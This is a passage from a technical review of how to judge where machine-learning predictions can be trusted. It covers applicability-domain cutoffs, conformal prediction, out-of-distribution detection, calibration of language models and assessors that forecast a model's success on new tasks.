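Limits such as 3p/n and the 95th percentile are conventions, set without regard to how large the errors are on either side. Schultz and colleagues instead choose the cutoff on the density dissimilarity d by checking where prediction errors are large and where the model's error bars can't be trusted.

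To get test cases far from the training data, they group the data into clusters of similar materials, leave out a whole cluster, train the model on the rest and predict the missing cluster. They combine these results with those from ordinary cross-validation, which holds out random parts of the data in turn. They then sort all the held-out predictions by d into ten groups.

A group counts as reliable in the first sense if its typical error is smaller than the error from always guessing the average outcome:

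RMSE/σ < 1

RMSE is the root-mean-square error and σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. For the second sense, the team divides each error by the model's own error bar, which gives a score z. If the error bars are right, these scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The team measures the area between the cumulative curve of the actual scores, O(z), and the ideal one, Φ(z):

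E = ∫ |O(z) − Φ(z)| dz

A group passes if this area is smaller than it would be for someone who always guessed the average and used σ as the error bar.

Schultz and colleagues tried this with four kinds of model on five data sets, covering the movement of impurities through metals, the embrittlement of reactor steel, the strength of steel, superconductors, and an artificial function. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a single cutoff on d perfectly separated the groups with small errors from those with large ones. A cutoff perfectly separated groups with reliable error bars from those with unreliable ones in only 9 of the 20. The two cutoffs can also be far apart. In the impurity data, one model's predictions beat the average in every group with d below 1, but its error bars were reliable only below 0.46, so an input with d = 0.7 would get a useful prediction with a misleading error bar.

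The dissimilarity identifies risky groups of inputs much better than it identifies individual failures. For single predictions, the team scored each cutoff with F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are good with the share of good predictions that are accepted. F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations. But in 7 of the 20, the best cutoff accepted practically every prediction, and F1 was fairly high only because most predictions were good. The dissimilarity still ranked good predictions above bad ones better than chance in all 20 combinations.

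Someone who needs smaller errors can apply the same method with a stricter standard. Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, a search for surfaces that hold on to their electrons unusually weakly or strongly. They required RMSE/σ of about 0.5 instead of 1, which put the cutoff at d = 0.97, and they kept about 10.5 million of 11 million candidate surfaces. When they calculated the energies of the most promising ones with a slower, more accurate method, about 80% of the results agreed with the predictions within the error bars.

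Their model also shows why searching for extremes is risky. It averages outcomes from the training data, so it cannot predict a value outside their range. Under ordinary cross-validation, its average error was 0.10 electronvolts. When the team trained it only on surfaces with values between 2 and 10 electronvolts and tested it on surfaces outside that range, the average error was 1.87 electronvolts.

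### The area of applicability

Ecologists have a similar problem when they turn scattered field samples into maps. A model might learn how soil life depends on climate from samples in Europe and North America, then predict soil life for the whole globe. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, mention a world map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) that covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although no training samples came from either region. They propose marking an "area of applicability" on such maps, where the cross-validation error holds on average.

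Their method has four steps:

1. Rescale each descriptor to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data.
2. Multiply it by its importance in the model. For the random forests in their simulations, importance is the increase in error when someone shuffles the values of that descriptor.
3. Measure the distance from the new location to the nearest training point in this weighted space.
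4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training points.

The result is the dissimilarity index, DI. In one of their illustrations, a location's nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance between training points is 2.29, so DI = 2.46/2.29 = 1.07. The location is slightly further from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

The cutoff comes from cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts called folds and predicts each point with a model trained on the other folds. Meyer and Pebesma therefore calculate each training point's DI from its nearest neighbour in a different fold, and use the 95th percentile of these values as the cutoff. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) provides software for the method. The package also counts the training points within the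 cutoff distance of each location, so users can tell a well-covered place from one that depends on a single sample.

Meyer and Pebesma tested six cutoffs, and the 95th percentile worked best. They invented 81 environmental variables for Europe that depended on climate in known ways, and sampled each at 25, 50, 75 and 100 random places, three times per sample size. This gave 972 mapping tasks in which they knew the true value everywhere. Inside the 95th-percentile boundary, the real error differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average, on variables that ran from 0 to 1 in their worked example. Outside it, the real error was considerably higher.

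The boundary depends on how the modeller forms the folds. In the example with ten points, the average distance between two training points is 9.2, so a point in the gap at 10.5 has a DI of 5.5/9.2 = 0.60. If the modeller holds out one point at a time, every training point has a neighbour at distance 1, so the cutoff is 0.11 and 10.5 is outside. If the modeller holds out a whole group at a time, the nearest remaining point is at least 11 away, so the cutoff is above 1 and 10.5 is inside. The two results are consistent because each boundary goes with a different error estimate. The first estimate is the error of predicting next to known data, and the second is the error of predicting across the gap.

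The two kinds of estimate can differ a lot. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which the share of variation explained ranged from 14% to 53%, depending on how the researchers evaluated the same kind of prediction. When the samples are clustered, random folds make a map look more accurate than it is. Folds made of separate regions usually have the opposite effect when the samples are well spread. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing folds so that the distances between held-out and training points match the distances from places on the map to the nearest samples.

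Weighting by importance also has a weakness, because the weights come from the training data. All 121 chemicals used to fit the fish equation are unreactive, so a measure of reactivity would hardly vary among them and would receive almost no weight. The weighted distance would then place acrolein close to the harmless alcohols, even if reactivity were included as a descriptor.

### When almost every input is an extrapolation

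A more basic objection is that large neural networks have inputs with thousands of dimensions, and in such spaces almost all points are far from each other. Suppose a training set has 1,000 points and 1,000 independent descriptors. For any one descriptor, a new value has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the training range. The chance that a new input stays within the range of all 1,000 descriptors is therefore (999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. The convex hull of the training points lies inside the box formed by these ranges, so it contains even fewer new inputs.

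Distances also become less informative in high dimensions. If the descriptors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two random points in 1,000 dimensions are on average about 44.7 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1, so a point's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than the other points.

Yousefzadeh and Cao cite a conclusion by Balestriero and colleagues that learning in more than 100 dimensions "almost always amounts to extrapolation". They add that many inputs lie outside the convex hull of the training data even in a data set with 23 dimensions and over a million training samples. Photographs have many thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel value, yet networks classify new ones very well. If nearly every correct prediction is an extrapolation, the fact that an input requires extrapolation is little reason to distrust the prediction.

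The usual reply is that distance should be measured in features that matter for the task. If we added 999 irrelevant descriptors to the fish data, such as digits from the chemicals' catalogue numbers, most new chemicals would lie outside the hull. The equation uses only log Kow, so it would predict their toxicity as well as before. Similarly, moving a dog ten pixels to the left in a photograph changes thousands of pixel values but leaves the animal the same. Yousefzadeh and Cao themselves stress that an input outside the hull may still be in-distribution. They maintain that people and models make more mistakes when they extrapolate, so they treat being outside the hull as a reason for caution.

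This reply answers the objection to measuring distance in raw inputs, but someone still has to find the right features. That can be hard. In the acrolein case, reactivity matters for the task, but nobody could learn that from the training data. For images and text, nobody can write down a complete list of relevant features. A common substitute is to measure distance between the network's internal activations, on the theory that training has kept what matters and discarded the rest.

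### A case in which the unfamiliar images lay closer

Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, tested this substitute on networks that classify skin lesions. The familiar images were magnified dermatoscope images from ISIC 2018, and the unfamiliar ones were smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20. Tran examined 13 trained versions of the network, each summarising an image in 16 activations, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance from each image to the nearest class of training images.

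In all 13 versions, the smartphone photographs had a lower median distance than new images from the familiar collection. Across the three training settings that Tran compared, the median squared distance ranged from 8.1 to 9.0 for the photographs and from 13.2 to 14.1 for the familiar images. When used to detect unfamiliar images, the distance had an average AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A threshold that flagged 95% of the photographs would also have flagged about 98% of the familiar images.

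Changing the formula didn't help. Tran tried eight scores in all, including nearest-neighbour distance with 1, 10 and 50 neighbours, kernel density, and a score based on the classifier's confidence. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.45. But the 16 activations did contain information about which collection an image came from. Tran trained small classifiers, called probes, on the same activations to distinguish the two collections, and they reached AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.81. However, training a probe requires labelled examples from both collections, so it can only recognise a kind of unfamiliar image that someone has already gathered.

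The networks were an unusually hard case for distance measures. Their developers had included the smartphone photographs, without diagnoses, in the training data and had trained the networks to make the two collections hard to tell apart. This is a common way to make a classifier work across different cameras and clinics. The distance-based scores did much better on an ordinary network without this training, with an average AUROC of 0.83. That is weak evidence that the training caused the difference, though, because the comparison involves a single network with a different design and 2,048 activations instead of 16.

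The audit also measures only whether the scores separate the two collections. It does not compare distance with diagnostic errors, so the networks may have classified many of the nearby photographs correctly. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.40 to 0.60, but nobody would know to reverse it without first checking it on images from both collections. Tran advises clinics that combine this kind of training with a distance-based alarm to test the alarm on images from the source that the network has learned to blend in.

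## Uncertainty estimates and where they stop being reliable

Distance measures use only the inputs. Many predictors also estimate their own error, for example by giving a probability for each possible answer or a range around a predicted number. Most of these estimates work much better on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. If they rose and fell with the real errors on both, a user could accept the predictions with low estimated error and check the others, without drawing a boundary in advance.

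### Noise and lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain because measurements vary or because there is too little data to tell which model is right. Statisticians call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty. For example, laboratories that test the same chemical on the same species of fish get slightly different results, and more training data won't remove that scatter. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, shrinks as relevant data accumulate. The fish equation's failure on acrolein is epistemic, since tests of similar aldehydes would have revealed it.

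A single probability does not separate the two. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 50%, the picture may be too blurred for anyone to tell, or the training set may have lacked that breed. Comparing several plausible models helps. Let H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ be the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Then:

H(average of the models' probabilities) = average of the models' H + disagreement

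The average on the right stands for noise and the disagreement for lack of data. Suppose two models must choose between "cat" and "dog". If both give "cat" 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is noise. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, their average prediction is still 50% and the total is 1 bit. But each model's own uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement.

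### Where the estimates come from

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes computes a score zₖ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. At that setting, scores of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" give probabilities of 95% and 5%. If the network is overconfident on held-out data, developers can raise T. With T = 2, the same scores give 82% and 18%. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the listed classes, so the formula assumes that one of those classes is correct.

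A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. When the outcome is a number, each network predicts a mean and a noise variance. The ensemble's variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the means. If five networks predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with a noise variance of 1, the ensemble's variance is 1 + 2 = 3. This estimate is reliable only if the networks disagree where they are wrong, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

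A Gaussian process begins with an assumption about how quickly the outcome can change. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between the outcomes at two inputs, which usually falls with the distance between them. With a common kernel and one exact measurement at distance d, the standard deviation of the prediction is:

s(d) = s₀ √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

Here s₀ is the standard deviation without any measurement, and ℓ is the distance over which outcomes stay similar. At d = 3, the uncertainty is almost exactly s₀ if ℓ is 1, but only 0.29 s₀ if ℓ is 10. Modellers normally estimate ℓ from the training data, so the error bars in an unexplored region depend on how smooth the outcome was in the explored one.

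There are two ways to get a confidence estimate from a language model. The first is to multiply the probabilities the model computes for each token in an answer, which gives the probability of that exact wording. This is a poor measure of whether the answer is true, because the same answer can be worded in different ways and the probability is split among them. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and "It is Paris" has 0.3, the model assigns 0.8 to the two together, which is higher than either number. The second way is to ask the model to state its confidence, as in "I am 80% sure". The model generates that number as text, and it is accurate only if training has tied it to how often the model is right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be more reliable than the underlying probabilities.

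### Conformal prediction

All these estimates depend on assumptions about the model. Conformal prediction needs only an assumption about the data, and it works with any predictor. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, describe the simplest version. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it goes as follows:

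1. Train the predictor on other data, then predict the 99 calibration cases.
2. Record the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, rounding up if necessary, and take the 90th smallest error as the half-width q.
4. For a new input with prediction ŷ, report the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

If the 90th smallest error is 0.5 and the prediction is 2.0, the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.5. The guarantee is:

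P(ŷ − q ≤ y ≤ ŷ + q) ≥ 0.9

The proof is by counting. The 99 sorted errors leave 100 places where the new error could fall, and 90 of these are at or below q. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to fall in each place, so it has a 90% chance of falling at or below q. Random draws from one source are exchangeable. Chemicals from a new catalogue may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases, because their errors may be consistently larger, and then more than 10% of them will exceed q. Repeated readings from one machine are not exchangeable with readings from the next machine either, because readings from the same machine resemble each other more.

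The guarantee holds on average. For any one set of 99 calibration cases, the true coverage (the share of intervals that contain the real value) typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Coverage can also differ between kinds of input. If 80% of new chemicals are alcohols and the intervals cover all of them, while the other 20% are ketones and the intervals cover half of them, average coverage is 90%, but a user who works only with ketones gets 50%.

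Wu and colleagues show the problem on artificial data whose noise is ten times as large in the middle of the range as at the ends. The conformal interval had the same width everywhere, so it was too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle. They improved the interval by training a second model to predict the size of the error and dividing each calibration error by that prediction. This still does not guarantee 90% coverage for each input.

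Reweighting can restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes. Each calibration error receives a weight:

w(x) = (frequency of x in use) / (frequency of x in the calibration source)

Suppose the calibration source is 80% alcohols and 20% ketones, and the 99 cases are 80 alcohols and 19 ketones. The two will be equally common in use, so each alcohol has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each ketone 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. When the new case is a ketone, the total weight, including its own, is 80 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 = 100, so q must be large enough to cover errors with a combined weight of 90. If every ketone error is larger than every alcohol error, the 80 alcohols contribute 50 and the 16 smallest ketone errors contribute 40. The half-width is then the 96th smallest error instead of the 90th.

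Tibshirani and colleagues proved this result in 2019, and Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) set out its conditions in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. The weights must be correct, every kind of input in use must also occur in the calibration source, and the relation between input and outcome must stay the same. If the new input is of a very rare kind, its weight can exceed 10% of the total. No calibration error is then large enough to set a limit on the interval, so the method returns an infinitely wide one, which amounts to giving no prediction.

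### How the estimates degrade under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of such estimates on shifted data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths, and measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For example, if a network assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on 100 pictures and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 0.2.

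Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary and mildly distorted pictures, but its calibration error rose considerably under strong distortion. Ensembles of ten networks held up best on the photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In a separate test with networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods were highly confident about images that contained no digits.

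Later results confirm the decline, but the advantage of ensembles varies. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) followed the same protocol on the most strongly distorted versions of a standard set of small photographs. The deep ensemble was again the best of four methods, but it classified only 57.5% of the pictures correctly and had a calibration error of 0.206. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that an ensemble of five networks that process graphs was little better than a single network, on either familiar or shifted data.

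Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering data sets, aiming for 95% coverage. On new cases from the same source as the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every data set. The team then tested cases that differed sharply from the training data, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than 28 days from tests of younger concrete, or the remaining life of jet engines with a type of fault absent from the training data. Under these shifts, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always give an interval fell to between 40% and 75%, and none was consistently better than the others.

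The methods failed in different ways. Intervals from tree-based models stopped changing beyond the edge of the training data. Ensembles ranked the errors in roughly the right order but made the intervals too narrow. Some Gaussian processes reached full coverage only with intervals twice as wide as the range of outcomes. Tuning on familiar data did not help, because improvements on that data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift.

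The twelfth method, reweighted conformal prediction, kept coverage close to 95% on the cases it answered but declined to answer 85% of the hard-shift cases. Where the new inputs lay beyond the training range, it declined 98%, which is reasonable when the calibration data contain nothing comparable. But only 67% of the few concrete predictions it made there contained the true value. It also gave answers for engines with the new fault, because their sensor readings overlapped with those of the old engines. The same readings now meant something different.

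Language models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) report a preregistered study in which models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The gap was larger on hard tasks, and the models were underconfident on the easiest ones, so a shift towards harder questions would probably make overconfidence worse. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also identifies overconfidence as the main failure. It shows that attempts to fix the problem can do harm, since one of the rival training methods tested on unfamiliar data cut average accuracy on language benchmarks by 21.3 percentage points.

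Training can improve calibration on new tasks, but not reliably. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models' confidence on mathematics and found better calibration on science and trivia questions, though clear gaps between confidence and accuracy remained. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a new method had a calibration error of 0.08 under a change of language, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that separate models and probes trained to predict correctness could improve calibration on familiar tasks, but the gains did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions.

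### A classifier for unreliable energy predictions

A chemistry project suggests that a network's activations can reveal errors that an ensemble misses. Interatomic potentials estimate a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, in place of a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) used a trained potential called AIMNet2, which computes 256 activations for each atom. Without changing AIMNet2, they trained a small classifier, PROBE, on these activations to predict whether AIMNet2's energy error would exceed 1.64 kilocalories per mole, the median error in the training data.

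On 3.76 million held-out molecules, PROBE correctly judged whether a prediction was reliable 71.6% of the time. Calling every prediction reliable would have been right 60% of the time. The comparison method used four trained copies of AIMNet2 and labelled a prediction unreliable if their disagreement was above the median. It was right 57.6% of the time, mainly because disagreement had a correlation of only 0.23 with error. The median cutoff mattered less, because although it labelled half the predictions unreliable when only 40% were, a perfect ranking of predictions by error would still have scored 90% with it.

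This is good evidence that PROBE works on molecules of the kinds it was trained on. Mehdi and colleagues did not run a real out-of-distribution test, such as training without heavy halogens and then testing on them. They leave that to future work and expect worse results on chemistry absent from the training data. They also ran PROBE on 2.4 million drug-like molecules, and it labelled 82% of the predictions reliable, but nobody has the reference energies needed to check those labels.

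### Do out-of-distribution detectors answer the wrong question?

If a model's confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, we can try to detect those inputs first and treat them separately. Most detectors for neural networks use the class probabilities of a classifier trained on familiar data, or the distances between its activations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this approach is wrong in principle.

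Their example is a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs that is then given a picture of an aeroplane. Training rewarded the network only for finding features that separate cats from dogs. If the aeroplane shares a feature typical of cats, the network may confidently classify it as a cat. Low confidence indicates that the network's output does not clearly favour cat or dog, and a large distance between activations indicates an unusual combination of the features it learned. Neither directly measures whether the image comes from a different source than the training data.

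Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using scores based on class probabilities. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar images, the networks accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Networks also make the opposite error, giving low confidence to photographs that show several objects even though they come from the same source as the training images.

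The usual remedies helped only in part:

- Adding an "anything else" class worked when the training examples for it resembled the later surprises. Trained with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", a network recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
- Training the network to be uncertain about a collection of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but reduced accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
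- Measuring epistemic uncertainty became less useful as familiar data accumulated. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, that uncertainty would vanish, but aeroplanes would still exist.

Even a perfect model of the familiar data cannot determine the best rule for detecting foreign data, because that rule also depends on where the foreign data lie. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign values follow the same distribution with mean 2. If we score values by how low their density is under the familiar distribution, values far from 0 in either direction count as suspicious, and the AUROC is 0.86. If only high values count as suspicious, it is 0.92.

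The argument is convincing for new classes, where every answer the network can give is wrong. It is weaker for inputs that come from a new source but still have a correct answer. Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the 95% cutoff, its confidence scores missed more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, a second collection with the same three possible answers. If the concern is errors, accepting those examples is a mistake only when the model gets them wrong.

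### When detection can be learned

Theorists have asked whether any algorithm trained only on familiar data could succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider sets of situations, each of which pairs a familiar source with a foreign one. Detection is learnable over such a set if, with more training data, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its class of classifiers allows. The same rate of improvement must hold in every situation in the set. Their main results are:

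- Over all possible situations, detection is not learnable for any class that contains at least two different rules for accepting and rejecting inputs.
- It can remain impossible even if the familiar and foreign sources never produce the same input. This holds for classes of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension) that can reject any given input and have no upper limit on the number of inputs they accept.
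- For fully connected neural networks and non-overlapping sources, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.
- With finitely many familiar sources and a bounded range of inputs, it is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar source, a single classifier must come as close as desired to the best possible result on the familiar data and on every foreign source paired with it.

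Overlap between the familiar and foreign sources shows why the general case fails. Suppose an input is equally common in both. If 1% of all inputs in use are foreign, the best choice is to accept it, and if 99% are foreign, the best choice is to reject it. The familiar training data are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which choice is right.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that this standard is stricter than necessary. It requires uniform learnability, in which the number of examples needed for a given accuracy has an upper limit known in advance. They also allow non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm is certain to finish and reach that accuracy, but the number of examples it will need can't be known beforehand.

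Even under the weaker standard, detection is not learnable if the only assumption is that the sources do not overlap. It becomes non-uniformly learnable if the sources are also more than a known distance τ apart, or if one of them has a density that changes smoothly enough. In both cases, it becomes uniformly learnable if the familiar data are also confined to a region of limited size. Assuming instead that the familiar region is convex makes detection learnable in two or more dimensions only if the familiar data also have a density, and then only non-uniformly.

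When the gap τ is known, Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm amounts to a nearest-neighbour cutoff that accepts inputs within τ of a training example. The theorem therefore justifies a distance threshold only if we know that the gap exists in the space where we measure distance. In the network never trained on dogs, the activations for cats and dogs overlapped, so there was no such gap.

### Abstention

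A predictor that can decline to answer does not need perfect confidence scores, as long as errors are more common at low confidence than at high confidence. Developers choose a cutoff by sorting test cases by confidence and plotting the error rate against the share of cases answered. The energy predictions that PROBE classified as reliable had an average error of 1.19 kilocalories per mole. For those classified as reliable with at least 90% confidence, the average error was 0.71, but only 24% of the molecules were classified as either reliable or unreliable with that much confidence.

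Take an invented test of 1,000 questions for an assistant:

| Confidence | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate if the assistant answers this group and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Medium | 300 | 30 | 5% |
| Low | 200 | 80 | 12% |

If the company can tolerate a 5% error rate, it might let the assistant answer questions in the high and medium groups, which make up 80% of the total. It should leave some margin, because 40 errors in 800 are compatible at 95% confidence with a true error rate as high as about 6.5%.

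Suppose the questions then become harder, so that 200 in every 1,000 have high confidence, 600 medium and 200 low, while the error rate within each group stays the same. The assistant still answers 800 questions but now gets 4 + 60 = 64 of them wrong, or 8%. The company can detect this from the confidence scores alone and meet its limit again by answering only the high-confidence questions.

Suppose instead that the mix stays the same but a change in the law makes some of the assistant's answers out of date. The error rate rises from 2% to 8% in the high group and from 10% to 25% in the medium group. The assistant again answers 800 questions and gets 40 + 75 = 115 wrong, or 14.4%. Even the high group's error rate now exceeds the limit, but the confidence scores have not changed. If the company checks 100 random answers and investigates whenever it finds ten or more errors, it will notice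 a rise to 14.4% about 92% of the time. At the original 5%, the same rule would give a false alarm about 3% of the time.

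## Predicting a language model's success on new tasks

Distance from the training data is hard to use with a large language model. A chemist can list the 121 chemicals behind the fish equation, but a language model may have learned from trillions of words, and developers often keep that corpus secret. Even someone with the full corpus would have to decide what makes two texts similar. The questions "Is 7,919 a prime number?" and "Is 7,920 a prime number?" look much alike, but the second is easy because 7,920 is even, while showing that 7,919 is prime takes about twenty trial divisions. A proof that there are infinitely many primes is hard to invent, but the corpus probably contains so many copies that a model can repeat one.

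The tests on which a model has been scored set the applicability domain for forecasts about it, whatever its training corpus contains. The model's familiarity with a text could still be a useful descriptor if it predicted success. The evidence that it does is mostly indirect. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) cites two studies from 2024 in which models did better on inputs to which they gave a higher probability. A model tends to give high probability to text that resembles its training data, so probability is a rough proxy for frequency in the corpus.

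The stand-in is too rough for some purposes. Mi and colleagues asked models whether phrases in five data sets were literal or figurative, then tried to predict the models' mistakes from the question alone. For several of the larger models, the average probability of the words did not catch a single mistake on the hardest data sets. Predictions improved when the team added more detailed measures, including the highest surprisal in the sentence. The surprisal of a token is:

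−log₂ P(token | preceding tokens)

A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A sentence can have ordinary average surprisal and still contain a phrase that the model misinterprets.

### Assessors

Another approach is to learn directly from a model's past successes and failures. An assessor is a separate model that does this. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, trace the idea to a paper from 2022. Each row of an assessor's training data contains an input, a description of the system (such as its size) and the score the system received. One row might hold a question about tax law, the description of a particular model, and "fail". From many such rows the assessor learns to estimate:

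P(success | input, system)

The estimate depends only on the new question and the description of the system, not on the system's own confidence. An outside auditor can therefore build the assessor. The estimate is also available before the system answers, so users can avoid running the system on questions it will probably get wrong.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied how best to train assessors for simpler models, using twenty data sets. The assessors often predicted a model's squared error better when they were trained on a compressed version of the error, in which extreme values count for less, and their predictions were then converted back. The researchers suspect that extreme errors are largely due to chance, so an assessor trained to match them closely learns misleading patterns.

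Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) set up *PredictaBoard*, a public test for assessors of language models. They collected the results of 41 models on 11,383 exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each assessor's only input was an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that represents its text. They paired each model with 12 assessors, one for each combination of four kinds of embedding and three kinds of classifier, for a total of 492 pairs.

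The main measure is the share of questions a user can keep while holding the model's error rate on them below a chosen limit, as when an assistant declines low-confidence questions. The score depends on both the model's accuracy and how well the assessor predicts its errors, so a model that always fails scores zero even though it is perfectly predictable.

Most of the assessors did little better than chance, even on new questions from the same benchmark, with AUROCs near 0.5. Only a few came near 0.7. At an error limit of 20%, the best pairs kept a good share of the questions, but this is a modest result because the best model was already right 75% of the time. The share dropped sharply at a limit of 10% and was almost zero for every pair at limits stricter than 5%.

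Pacchiardi and colleagues then applied the assessors to BIG-Bench Hard, a different benchmark with 5,761 questions. The shares fell further, and the best pairs changed. Some of this may not be due to the assessors, because the measure also depends on how accurate the models are on the new benchmark. The collection has no BIG-Bench Hard results for the three versions of GPT-4o, one of which is the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro.

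### Rating what a task demands

An assessor that works from the wording of a question may learn patterns that hold only in one benchmark. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the wording with ratings of what the question requires. Eleven of its 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or on the internet. Atypicality is a substitute for searching the secret training corpus, but it is only a judgement made from the question itself.

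The method has four steps:

1. Rate each question from 0 to 5 on every scale, where 5 means "5 or more". GPT-4o does this with a written guide that describes each level and gives examples.
2. Run the model on a large set of rated questions and score its answers. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and tested 15 models.
3. For each scale, take the questions on which no other demand is higher, and plot the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which a curve fitted to these points crosses 50%.
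4. Rate a new question in the same way and compare its demands with the model's abilities.

For knowledge of natural sciences, about 3,800 questions met the condition in step 3. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3, so it has an even chance of answering correctly on questions at about that level and a better chance on easier ones.

As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should be able to meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. This is meant to make level 3 in logic comparable to level 3 in chemistry. The rule is loose in practice. For example, Zhou and colleagues mention the Sally–Anne test as a possible level 4 in modelling other minds. In that test, someone looks for a marble where she left it because she doesn't know it has been moved. Most children pass it by about the age of five.

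To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 cases and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. This shows that GPT-4o applies the guide much as its writers do. Using raters from outside the project would have made the test stronger.

### One task on the scales

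Here is an invented question for a small model: "A tenant pays £900 on the first of each month. Her contract requires two full months' notice, counted from the next rent day. She gives notice on 9 March. How much rent does she still have to pay?" The notice period runs from 1 April to 31 May, so the answer is £1,800.

Suppose that four scales matter and that, on each of them, the model's chance of success follows the same curve:

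P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.5 × (demand − ability)))

The ratings, the abilities and the steepness of 1.5 are all made up:

| Scale | Demand | Model's ability | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 2.2 | 57% |
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | 3.1 | 84% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 2.6 | 92% |
| Applied knowledge, including law | 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

Logical reasoning has the lowest of the four chances, which suggests that the model is slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. Multiplying the four chances would give 42%, but that counts some failures twice, because the questions used for the logic curve also require abilities measured by the other scales.

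Now suppose the contract has several exceptions that depend on each other, which raises the logical demand to 4. The curve for logic then gives 6%. The text is still about rent and notice periods, so a measure of topic similarity would hardly change.

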